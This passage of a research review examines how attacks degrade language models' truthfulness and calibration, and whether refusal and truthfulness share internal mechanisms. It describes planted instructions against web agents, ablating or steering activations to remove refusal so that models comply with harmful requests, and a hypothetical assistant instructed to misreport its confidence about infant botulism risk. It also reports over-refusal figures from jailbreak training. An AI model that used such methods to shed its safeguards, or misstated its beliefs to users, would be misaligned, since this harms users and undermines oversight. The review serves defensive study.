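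Across three datasets, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On one dataset, LLaMA 3 8B began with 87% accuracy and a nearly perfect ECE of 0.016. On average, the attacks lowered its accuracy to 49% and raised its ECE to about 0.335. The strongest attack lowered its accuracy to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

These figures also show that LLaMA's average confidence fell during the attack. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so average confidence was at least 85% before the attack and at most 82% during it. The model became overconfident because its accuracy fell by 38 points while its confidence fell much less.

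Singh and colleagues also measured confidence after each layer of the network. On original articles, it rose too high in the upper layers and then fell in the last ones. This correction failed on articles rewritten in a sensational or emotional tone, and these rewrites raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.22 to 0.40. Neutral and objective rewrites changed ECE by no more than 0.10.

These rewrites might make the models worse at any task, not just at judging truth, and the researchers haven't yet run a control to find out. Writing style is also a clue to whether an article is reliable, especially for a model that can't check the facts. Style is less likely to mislead a model on a question about honey, because the model has already learned the answer.

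Planted instructions can have a similar effect on models that act on web pages. *Too Fast to Doubt* (2026) tested four configurations on 1,440 tasks with two kinds of planted text. ECE ranged from 7% to 53% across the eight combinations and was above 38% in six. On tasks that the models had got right without an attack, the attack usually lowered the probability of the correct action. But when a model switched to a wrong action, it often gave that action a high probability.

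Fastowski and colleagues found that false claims can make one small model slightly more certain. The image attack is the clearest case of an attacker deliberately raising a model's confidence in wrong answers. Researchers have done little to test whether an attacker can also raise the confidence percentages that a leading chatbot states for its wrong answers.

### How often models guess without an attack

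Models can be overconfident before anyone attacks them. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* argues that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for answers that a program can check, is likely to push them towards overconfidence even if they start out well calibrated.

A simple sign of overconfidence is answering when the model doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 for the current version. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

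hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly.

The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% | November 2026 |
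| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The 59% rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not all of its answers. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 12 of the others and decline to answer about 8. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than any other model on the test except Claude Fable 5.2, but it seldom declines to answer when it doesn't have the right answer.

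A model's willingness to guess can change without much change in what it knows. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. Training choices therefore probably explain much of the difference between models.

These rates are a baseline for studies of attacks, since models make many confident errors without being attacked. AA-Omniscience doesn't require models to give their confidence as a percentage, so it can't show whether a model that guesses would have stated low confidence.

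### Is miscalibration dishonest?

Suppose a crafted input leads a model to state that it is 55% sure honey is unsafe for babies. Whether this is dishonest depends on how sure the model actually is, which may differ from both the stated figure and the model's accuracy. If the input has made the model doubt the danger, the figure is honest but miscalibrated, whereas if the model is as sure as before, the figure misreports its belief. The figure may also reflect no degree of belief at all, if the model has only produced a number typical of such replies.

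Obadinma and Zhu compared the confidence that models stated with the probabilities they gave to their answer tokens. The attacks made the two agree less, which the researchers interpret as damage to honesty. But token probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief. A model that has just written a paragraph arguing for "no" will then give "no" a high probability, whether or not the argument was good.

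Another of their experiments suggests that the percentages often carry little information. The researchers removed words from the questions, starting with the most important. Even with most of a question missing, average confidence stayed within 15 points of the original, although the models changed their answers more and more often. If a model still states fairly high confidence when most of the question is gone, that figure isn't a useful measure of its uncertainty. When such a model's stated confidence falls after a few typos, the drop looks more like measurement error than lying.

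Good calibration wouldn't prove that a model is honest. Obadinma and Zhu point out that a model could become well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

The case for calling a model dishonest is stronger when someone has told it how confident to sound. In Obadinma and Zhu's experiments, explicit instructions about confidence changed the model's stated confidence a great deal, far more than corrupting the text did. A honey seller could therefore instruct a shopping assistant to describe the risk of botulism as uncertain, without searching for a trigger. If the assistant still treats the risk as certain when it plans a baby's menu, it is misreporting its belief to the parent, even though it answers "no" when asked whether babies can eat honey.

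## Do refusing and telling the truth share internal mechanisms?

The mechanisms for refusing and telling the truth overlap in the small open models that researchers have examined, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the same mechanism. Experiments have also had conflicting results about how the two behaviours affect each other. Removing models' ability to refuse made them slightly less truthful, but pushing a model hard towards truthfulness made it comply with most harmful requests.

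This disagreement matters because shared machinery wouldn't guarantee shared protection. If strengthening one weakens the other, a developer may have to trade them off.

### Finding and removing a direction

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern of change in the numbers, and some directions correspond to concepts or behaviours.

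Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless).

They calculated this difference at many points in the model and kept the version that controlled refusal best. Researchers can use a direction in two ways. Steering adds some multiple α of it to the activations x, while removal (or ablation) deletes only the part of x that lies along it:

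steering: x′ = x + αr

removal: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and x · r̂ is the component of x along r. If that component is zero, removing it changes nothing, but steering still moves x away from its normal value. Steering is therefore more likely to disturb other behaviour, especially when α is large.

Adding the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. Arditi and colleagues caution that they named the direction for what it does, and that it might represent something like harm or danger.

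### What happened to TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues also checked whether removing the direction damaged the models in other ways. These are the average changes across all 13 models, calculated from their published scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.5 points | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 points | 9 of 13 |
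| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 points | 10 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | −0.3 points | 8 of 13 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Common sense | 0.0 points | 7 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | −3.2 points | 13 of 13 |

TruthfulQA scores fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The drops are small, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The three smallest models lost the most (4.6 to 5.9 points), and the three with at least 70 billion parameters lost 1.0 to 2.3.

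Arditi and colleagues' simple explanation is that TruthfulQA contains topics close to those that models refuse to discuss, including misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth.

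In this example, the model's tendency to resist dubious requests also protected it from a false premise. A question about feeding a baby doesn't sound dubious, so the same tendency might not help there. Losing the ability to refuse also doesn't always make a model accept a false premise. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it produced an offer to help, followed by an explanation that the Earth is round.

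The experiment also didn't compare plain questions with crafted versions of them, so these drops aren't evidence about induced falsehood.

### Refusing because it's harmful, or because the answer is unknown

Later work has found that one direction doesn't cover all the reasons models decline requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted directions for 11 categories of declined requests, such as hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to 0.

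Steering along any of these directions at the chosen strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The main difference was how Gemma worded its refusals, for example as a moral objection or as a statement that it has no body.

Removing directions showed the differences more clearly. Removing any one category's direction reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals in a mixed test, while removing a direction built from all 11 categories reversed 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core with more specialised parts around it.

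The refusals most relevant to truthfulness are "I don't know" responses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared them with safety refusals using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. In all six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. They diverged sharply only in the last layers, where the reason for refusing seems to be determined.

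A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from a model's activations also recognised "I don't know" refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on "I don't know" refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal share internal mechanisms, but it doesn't show whether refusing and telling the truth do, because a model that declines to answer hasn't made a true or false claim about the world.

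Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how pushing a model's activations towards or away from refusal changes its answers. Without intervention, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. Pushing towards refusal made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals. Pushing away from refusal turned most refusals into confident, made-up answers but left the originally correct answers intact.

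Kazei concludes that the refusal direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it. If this also holds for larger models, weakening refusal should cause falsehoods mainly on questions the model can't answer. A model that has learned that honey is unsafe for babies would still give that answer. But the experiment used no misleading text or pressure, so it doesn't show whether the refusal direction helps the model keep that answer when challenged.

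### Pushing a model towards the truth

The clearest evidence that truthfulness and refusal conflict comes from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), which applied two existing methods for increasing truthfulness to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Inference-time intervention (ITI) finds the attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) most closely linked to truthful answers and pushes their activations toward truthful answers. TruthX trains a separate network to find a "truthful" direction and then steers the model along it.

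Both methods raised TruthfulQA scores, and both increased harmful compliance on AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests. ITI had a similar side effect on the older Llama 2 chat models, which then gave unsafe replies to 9–26% of AdvBench requests and 8–24% of StrongReject requests, with no clear trend by model size. Mahmoud and colleagues don't give these rates without ITI, but Arditi and colleagues report that unmodified Llama 2 models complied with at most 0.5% of a different set of harmful requests.

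Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction that controls false answers. They trained a small add-on to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, allowing it to shift the model's activations along only one direction. Steering along this direction should make the model less truthful, and steering against it (a negative α) more truthful.

| Steering strength α | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
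|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (less truthful) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 (more truthful) | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At −1, accuracy fell slightly and safety hardly changed. At −2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, and unsafe replies rose by 1.4 and 2.5 points in the two collections of requests. Safety dropped sharply at −3, where the model gained 5.8 points of accuracy but gave unsafe replies to 28% of requests in one collection and 41% in the other. At −5, it answered about a quarter of the TruthfulQA questions correctly and complied with most harmful requests.

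The sudden jump suggests that strong steering may have pushed the activations so far from normal that refusal broke down. Some published replies support this. One begins "I'm't excited" and another "I'm'd be happy", as if the model had started a refusal and then become ungrammatical. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how steering in a random direction at the same strength affects refusal, or how the steered model does on unrelated tasks, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to truthfulness.

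General damage can't fully explain the results, because accuracy kept rising as the steering got stronger. But the accuracy scale is hard to interpret. The unmodified model scores 14.4% in this table but 34.8% on a standard TruthfulQA measure elsewhere in the paper, so the table probably uses a different scoring method.

### The same attention heads

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. For each head, they measured how much the probability of a right answer and of a wrong answer fell:

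influence = fall in log P(wrong answer) − fall in log P(right answer).

A positive result means the head had been supporting the wrong answer. They repeated the procedure with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, to find the heads that support refusal. Many heads appeared in both groups. Steering the model towards truthfulness weakened the heads that supported wrong answers, which also weakened refusal.

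They then disabled the 20 heads with the greatest overlap, and the model complied with harmful requests substantially more often. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal. The researchers do not report that disabling these heads changed the model's accuracy, so the experiment does not confirm that the heads also cause false answers.

The overlap may also come partly from the test format. Both searches used questions with options labelled A and B, which the model had to answer with a single letter. A head that helps the model compare options or choose a letter could appear in both groups without carrying any information about truth or harm. The refusal search also used only the 157 StrongReject prompts on which steering had already produced a harmful reply, so it may have favoured heads that the steering affected.

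### Separating the two sets of features

A single head can carry several kinds of information, so Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method for protecting refusal during further training has four steps:

1. Find the attention heads that support both refusals and wrong answers.
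2. Use the autoencoder to find the features most important for refusals of about 200 harmful prompts, and those most important for wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions.
3. Drop any feature that appears on both lists, and treat the remaining refusal features as a protected region S.
4. During training, remove the part of each update g that would change S, so that g′ = g − (projection of g onto S).

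In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, either alone or with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. As a control, they also protected randomly chosen features.

| Training | Common-sense accuracy | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongReject | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Clean data, no protection | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
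| Clean data, refusal protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| 10% harmful data, no protection | 80.6% | 55.2% | 57.5% | 34.0% |
| 10% harmful data, random features protected | 82.6% | 40.0% | 23.0% | – |
| 10% harmful data, refusal protected | 82.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 37.8% |

This is the most convincing part of the study because it includes a control, and protecting the chosen features worked far better than protecting random ones. TruthfulQA scores also rose by two or three points without the loss of safety seen under steering. If truthfulness and refusal depended on exactly the same mechanism, improving one without affecting the other should have been impossible. However, the researchers didn't combine this protection with ITI or TruthX, so it is unclear whether the protection would remove the trade-off those methods cause.

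### Steering for harmless reasons also weakens refusal

Steering can weaken refusal even when it isn't aimed at truthfulness. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to follow instructions or produce a particular data format made jailbreaks more successful. A loss of safety after steering for truthfulness is therefore weak evidence of a special connection between refusal and truthfulness.

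In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found a geometric explanation for steering's effect on jailbreaks. They steered six open models towards a range of traits and measured how often a simple jailbreak succeeded. In the five larger models, a steering direction's effect on jailbreak success correlated with its similarity to the refusal direction at −0.92 to −0.95. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the steering direction pointed away from refusal and less often when it pointed towards it.

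A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect jailbreaks. Steering towards coordinating with other AIs made models harder to jailbreak, while steering towards self-awareness made them easier to jailbreak. The sycophancy direction pointed away from the refusal direction, so steering towards sycophancy generally increased jailbreak success. This is some evidence for a link between resisting users' opinions and resisting their harmful requests, though a general tendency to go along with users could explain both.

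The part of a steering direction that weakens refusal also seems to be removable. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for the component that most damaged refusal, while requiring that steering keep its intended effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering had raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the component lowered the rate to 2.3%, while removing the standard refusal direction instead lowered it only to 10.8%. They steered for self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, but nobody seems to have tried the same method on a truthfulness direction.

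### An argument from optimisation

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that hallucinations and jailbreaks have a common mathematical structure, so a defence against one should help against the other. For a jailbreak, the attacker searches for an input x that makes a harmful reply y* likely, which means minimising:

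jailbreak loss = −log P(y* | x).

They describe a hallucination as misplaced attention. Let Aₜ be the share of the model's attention that goes to a chosen position t in the input, and let Aⱼ be the share that goes to another position j. For each output token, the loss is:

hallucination loss = −log Aₜ + λ Σⱼ log Aⱼ,

where λ sets how strongly the loss discourages attention to other positions. Jin and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the two losses approach the same limit as one reply and one position come to dominate. They also argue that changing the input to reduce one loss tends to reduce the other.

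The argument has two serious weaknesses. First, the result about limits requires λ to be close to zero, while the result about changes to the input requires λ to be large, so they describe different situations. Second, the hallucination loss has no term that depends on whether an answer is false. A model that correctly answers the honey question may also need to concentrate its attention on one part of the input, the baby's age, in which case the same mathematics would link jailbreaks to correct answers.

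Their experiments are more informative. They took two methods for reducing hallucination and two defences against jailbreaks, and tested each one on both problems. The models were LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, small systems that accept images as well as text. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Designed to reduce | Correct answers (HallusionBench) | Successful jailbreaks (FigStep) |
|---|---|---|---|
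| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

Every method helped with both problems, and the same was true for MiniGPT-4. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration, but found that methods for increasing truthfulness made harmful compliance worse.

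The methods may explain the difference. The jailbreak defences here add cautionary instructions to the prompt, which could make a model examine an image more carefully as well as refuse more often. FigStep hides harmful requests in images, so a method that changes how the model reads images could disrupt the attack without strengthening refusal. None of the four methods trains the model to refuse, and HallusionBench tests for ordinary mistakes about images, not mistakes caused by an attacker.

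### Separate vectors for separate traits

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To extract one, researchers write pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be malicious and to be kind. They ask the model the same questions under both instructions and compare its activations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to models that haven't yet had chat training, using five pairs of instructions and 20 questions for each trait.

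The method treats sycophancy, hallucination and malice (which it calls "evil") as separate traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines a sycophantic model as one that puts praise and agreement first, a hallucinating model as one that makes up facts to seem knowledgeable, and a malicious model as one that wants people to suffer. Any of these traits could lead a model to tell a parent that honey is safe, so induced falsehoods may have several internal causes.

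Separate vectors don't prove separate mechanisms, because the method produces one vector for each trait that researchers choose to study. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions also looked distinct but turned out to share many features. None of the three traits matches harmful compliance, either. A model can help with a dangerous request because it is eager to please, without malice.

### Overlap can protect or interfere

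Even if refusal and truthfulness shared a mechanism, refusal training would protect truthfulness only if strengthening refusal also strengthened truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it does, since TruthfulQA scores fell when refusal was removed. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since refusal collapsed as TruthfulQA scores rose. Both studies include Llama 3 8B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict.

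The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that neither effect comes from a mechanism for truth itself. TruthfulQA scores could drop because some questions resemble the ones models refuse, and refusal could collapse as a side effect of strong steering. Refusing and telling the truth would still share a mechanism for declining to answer, which would matter when the honest answer is "I don't know".

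Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and even the largest models tested are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Joad and colleagues made models refuse almost everything, but the other researchers mostly weakened refusal or altered some other trait. To find out how strengthening refusal through training affects truthfulness under attack, a developer needs to test the trained model's answers.

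## Does training a model to refuse make it more truthful under attack?

Refusal training probably doesn't make a model much more truthful under attack, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could train a model only to resist jailbreaks, then measure how often it still gives false answers under attacks such as false claims and user pressure.

In the closest experiment, from September 2026, safety training made three small models harder to jailbreak but lowered their scores on trick questions in five of six comparisons. Training the same models on trick questions also made them harder to jailbreak, so protection may carry over in only one direction.

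### What the defences learn to detect

Developers have three main defences against jailbreaks, and all of them learn from examples of harm:

| Defence | What it learns from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful requests paired with refusals, often with some harmless requests that sound sensitive | Makes the model decline |
| Circuit breakers | Collections of harmful and harmless text | Scramble the model's activations when they look harmful |
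| Harmful-content classifiers | Labelled examples of content the developer prohibits | Block the prompt or the reply from outside the model |

The honey question may trigger none of them. It isn't a harmful request, so refusal training gives the model no reason to decline it. A false "yes" reads like ordinary feeding advice, and a classifier would need to know about infant botulism to distinguish it from true advice about bananas. JailFlip's questions passed one harmful-input filter more easily than typical jailbreak prompts did.

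The defences can still help if the crafted input itself looks suspicious. In the experiments with fabricated evidence, almost all of the newer models' resistance came from classifiers that blocked the input. A developer could also prohibit health misinformation, and a classifier might then catch the honey leaflet.

A model can refuse to answer a harmless question because the prompt looks like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The share of harmless but jailbreak-like prompts that the model answered also fell, from 98% to 73%. They recorded only whether the model answered these prompts, not whether its answers were true.

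### Two papers that nearly ran the test

Irpan et al. and Han et al. both trained some models to resist sycophancy and others to resist jailbreaks, in several cases starting from the same model. Testing the jailbreak-trained models for sycophancy would have been a direct test of this question, but neither group reports doing so. They tested those models only on jailbreaks, unnecessary refusals and general ability.

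The general-ability results do show how jailbreak training affects accuracy on plain questions. In a similar check for *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse all questions about either mathematics or biology, then tested it on other subjects.

| Study | Model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, refuses mathematics | Humanities and social science | 83.6% | 84.6% |
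| Nikolić and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, refuses biology | Easy competition mathematics | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| Irpan and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, resists jailbreaks | MMLU exam questions | 81.4%* | 82.7% |
| Irpan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists jailbreaks | MMLU exam questions | 90.3%* | 85.4% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, trained on saved refusals | GPQA science questions | 57.1% | 16.7% |
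| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, trained on its own fresh replies | GPQA science questions | 57.1% | 37.9% |
| Han and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, trained on saved refusals | GPQA science questions | 62.6% | 3.5% |
| Han and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, trained on its own fresh replies | GPQA science questions | 62.6% | 57.6% |

*Taken from the sycophancy experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

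None of this training clearly improved a model's accuracy, and some of it did severe damage. Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 16.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. Han and colleagues also report that training on saved refusals made gpt-oss-20b refuse far too often.

Damage of this kind could mislead a study of truthfulness. If a model gets 17% of plain questions right and 15% under attack, the attack appears to lower its accuracy by only two points. The model looks robust, but only because its accuracy was already low.

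### Safety training and trick questions

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It mainly studies the reverse, whether training on trick questions makes a model harder to jailbreak. The questions came from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum known for absurd logic. They contain false premises, hidden goals, wordplay and other traps. A question in this style might be: "Honey never spoils, so if my baby eats honey, will she never get ill?"

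The researchers trained three small reasoning models in several ways and tested each version on both jailbreaks and 1,000 new trick questions. One version learned from 5,000 safety examples, none of them jailbreaks. Half were plainly harmful requests, and half were harmless requests that sounded sensitive. Another version was trained with SInternal, a more elaborate safety method that teaches a model to check whether answers are safe, then rewards it for safety and sound reasoning.

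In the table, "jailbreaks" is the average share of replies rated unsafe or controversial across three jailbreak tests. "Tricks" is the average score on the trick questions, from 0 to 5.

| Model | Measure | No extra training | Safety examples | SInternal | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Jailbreaks | 66% | 58% | 34% | 59% |
| | Tricks | 2.12 | 2.21 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | Jailbreaks | 61% | 53% | 8% | 54% |
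| | Tricks | 3.63 | 3.41 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreaks | 59% | 49% | 10% | 45% |
| | Tricks | 3.95 | 3.72 | 3.77 | 4.25 |

Safety training made every model harder to jailbreak. The trick-question score rose slightly in one case and fell in the other five. SInternal made models much harder to jailbreak than the safety examples did, but it also lowered the trick-question score more on average (by 0.48 points, compared with 0.12). When the researchers gave either kind of safety training to models that had already been trained on trick questions, the score fell in all six cases.

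If learning to resist jailbreaks taught a model to resist misleading text in general, these scores should have risen. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers ran each kind of training only once per model and some of the changes are small. The safety examples also lowered the models' average on five reasoning tests by 0.9 to 1.7 points, so part of the decline in these scores may reflect a general loss of ability. Trick questions also aren't quite attacks on truthfulness, because they have no plain versions to compare them with, and many depend on wordplay.

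The results in the opposite direction are more positive. Training on trick questions lowered jailbreak success in eight of nine comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, compared with 8.7 for training on safety examples. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so they weren't just refusing everything. The two kinds of training differed in more than subject matter, though. The trick-question set had 72,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the safety set, and the training methods were different. Just under 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, and the researchers didn't test training without them.

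Wang and colleagues suggest that practising on trick questions makes models vigilant, in the sense that they habitually look past the surface of a request. The models' written reasoning only partly supports this. Among models given the safety examples, those that had first practised on trick questions were no better at recognising the real request behind a disguise, but they were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to apply a safety rule before planning anything harmful. They seem to have become better at acting on a suspicion.

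The paper also includes a mathematical argument about when such protection should carry over. In simplified form, it puts a limit on how far a disguise can shift a model's internal representation of a request:

shift ≤ ρ × (E cos α + L sin α).

Here ρ is how much the disguise changes the surface of the prompt, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of surface change the model met in training. E is small if the model learned its training examples well, and L is the model's sensitivity to kinds of change that the training didn't cover. Learning the training examples well guarantees a small shift when α is zero, because only E matters then, but not when α is 90 degrees, where only L matters.

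The argument relies on a simplified model of the network, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure any of these quantities. It could still explain why protection might carry over in only one direction. Trick questions mislead in many ways, so they may cover some of the changes that jailbreaks make. Refusal training covers various ways of asking for something harmful, which may have little in common with a false claim about pasteurised honey.

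### What a direct test would need

A direct test could use the same small models. It would have five steps:

1. Make several copies of a model. Train some to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and train others for just as long on unrelated harmless text. The second group is a control for damage from training itself.
2. Check that the refusal-trained copies really do resist jailbreaks, including new ones that an attacker develops against them.
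3. Choose factual questions that the original model answers correctly and consistently.
4. Attack each copy with rewording, planted claims, user pressure, instructions to answer falsely and attacks on confidence. Search for new attacks against each copy, because an attack tuned to the original model might fail after any training at all.
5. Count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, both with and without the attack.

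For each copy, the damage done by the attack is the rise in false answers between the plain question and the crafted input. The protection from refusal training is then the rise for the control copies minus the rise for the refusal-trained ones. These invented results for 100 questions show why refusals need their own column:

| Copy and condition | Correct | False | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, plain question | 95 | 3 | 2 |
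| Control, under attack | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Refusal-trained, plain question | 93 | 3 | 4 |
| Refusal-trained, under attack | 61 | 10 | 29 |

The refusal training mostly turned falsehoods into refusals and didn't make the model better at telling the truth. Under attack, false answers rise by 32 points in the control and by only 7 in the refusal-trained copy, but the two give almost the same number of correct answers. A refusal is still better for a parent who would have believed the falsehood.

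Attacks on confidence would need a separate measure, such as the change in calibration.

### General preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether broader training on people's preferences makes models more truthful. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons between replies. The models first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then learned from the comparisons themselves by one of two methods.

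Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about a quarter on average, and most of the fall came from the imitation step. Agreement with biased statements about groups of people rose from under 40% to over 80%. But the models got better at recognising immoral actions, failing to identify 38% to 40% of them after training, down from 56.8% before.

Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more sycophantic, which would explain why they agreed with more biased statements. A general tendency to say "yes" could also explain the apparent improvement in ethics. The ethics test asked whether each action was wrong, and all of them were, so a model that always said "yes" would have got a perfect score.

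This is only indirect evidence about refusal training, because the preference data mixed refusals with ordinary helpful replies. The questions also weren't adversarial, and the models are very small by current standards. But the result does show that developers can't assume training a model on replies people prefer will make it more truthful.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to decline when it would otherwise give a wrong answer. This differs from safety refusal, where the model should decline even if it knows the answer. Training a model to avoid wrong answers is closer to training it to be truthful, so if any refusal training protects against false answers, this kind should.

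Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that refusal training protects against some errors much better than others. Some mistakes occur when a model knows little about the subject and produces something plausible, such as a birthplace for an obscure person. Others occur when it follows a strong but misleading association and may say, for example, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it rightly associates with him. To separate the two kinds, the researchers stopped information about the named person from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed.

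They then trained LLaMA 3 8B to decline on one kind of error while keeping its correct answers, and tested it on new questions:

| Trained to decline | Declined when ignorant | Declined when misled by an association | Declined when its answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from ignorance | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Errors from association | 23.5% | 33% | – |

After refusal training on errors caused by ignorance, the model declined to answer about as often when it was right as when an association had misled it. Its refusals on questions about familiar subjects were therefore almost useless as a sign of error. Cheang and colleagues found that the model's activations looked much the same in these two cases, so the training had little basis for telling them apart.

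Errors from association were also more common for well-known subjects, and honey is well known. If a model wrongly accepts that pasteurised honey is safe for babies because it strongly associates pasteurising with food safety, training it to say it doesn't know might not help. But Cheang and colleagues studied spontaneous mistakes, so it is unclear how the same model would respond to a planted claim.

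### Comparing released models

Another approach is to check whether the released models that best resist jailbreaks are also the most honest and least sycophantic. Companies publish many of the relevant results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The comparison is difficult because released models differ in much more than their refusal training, including in general capability.

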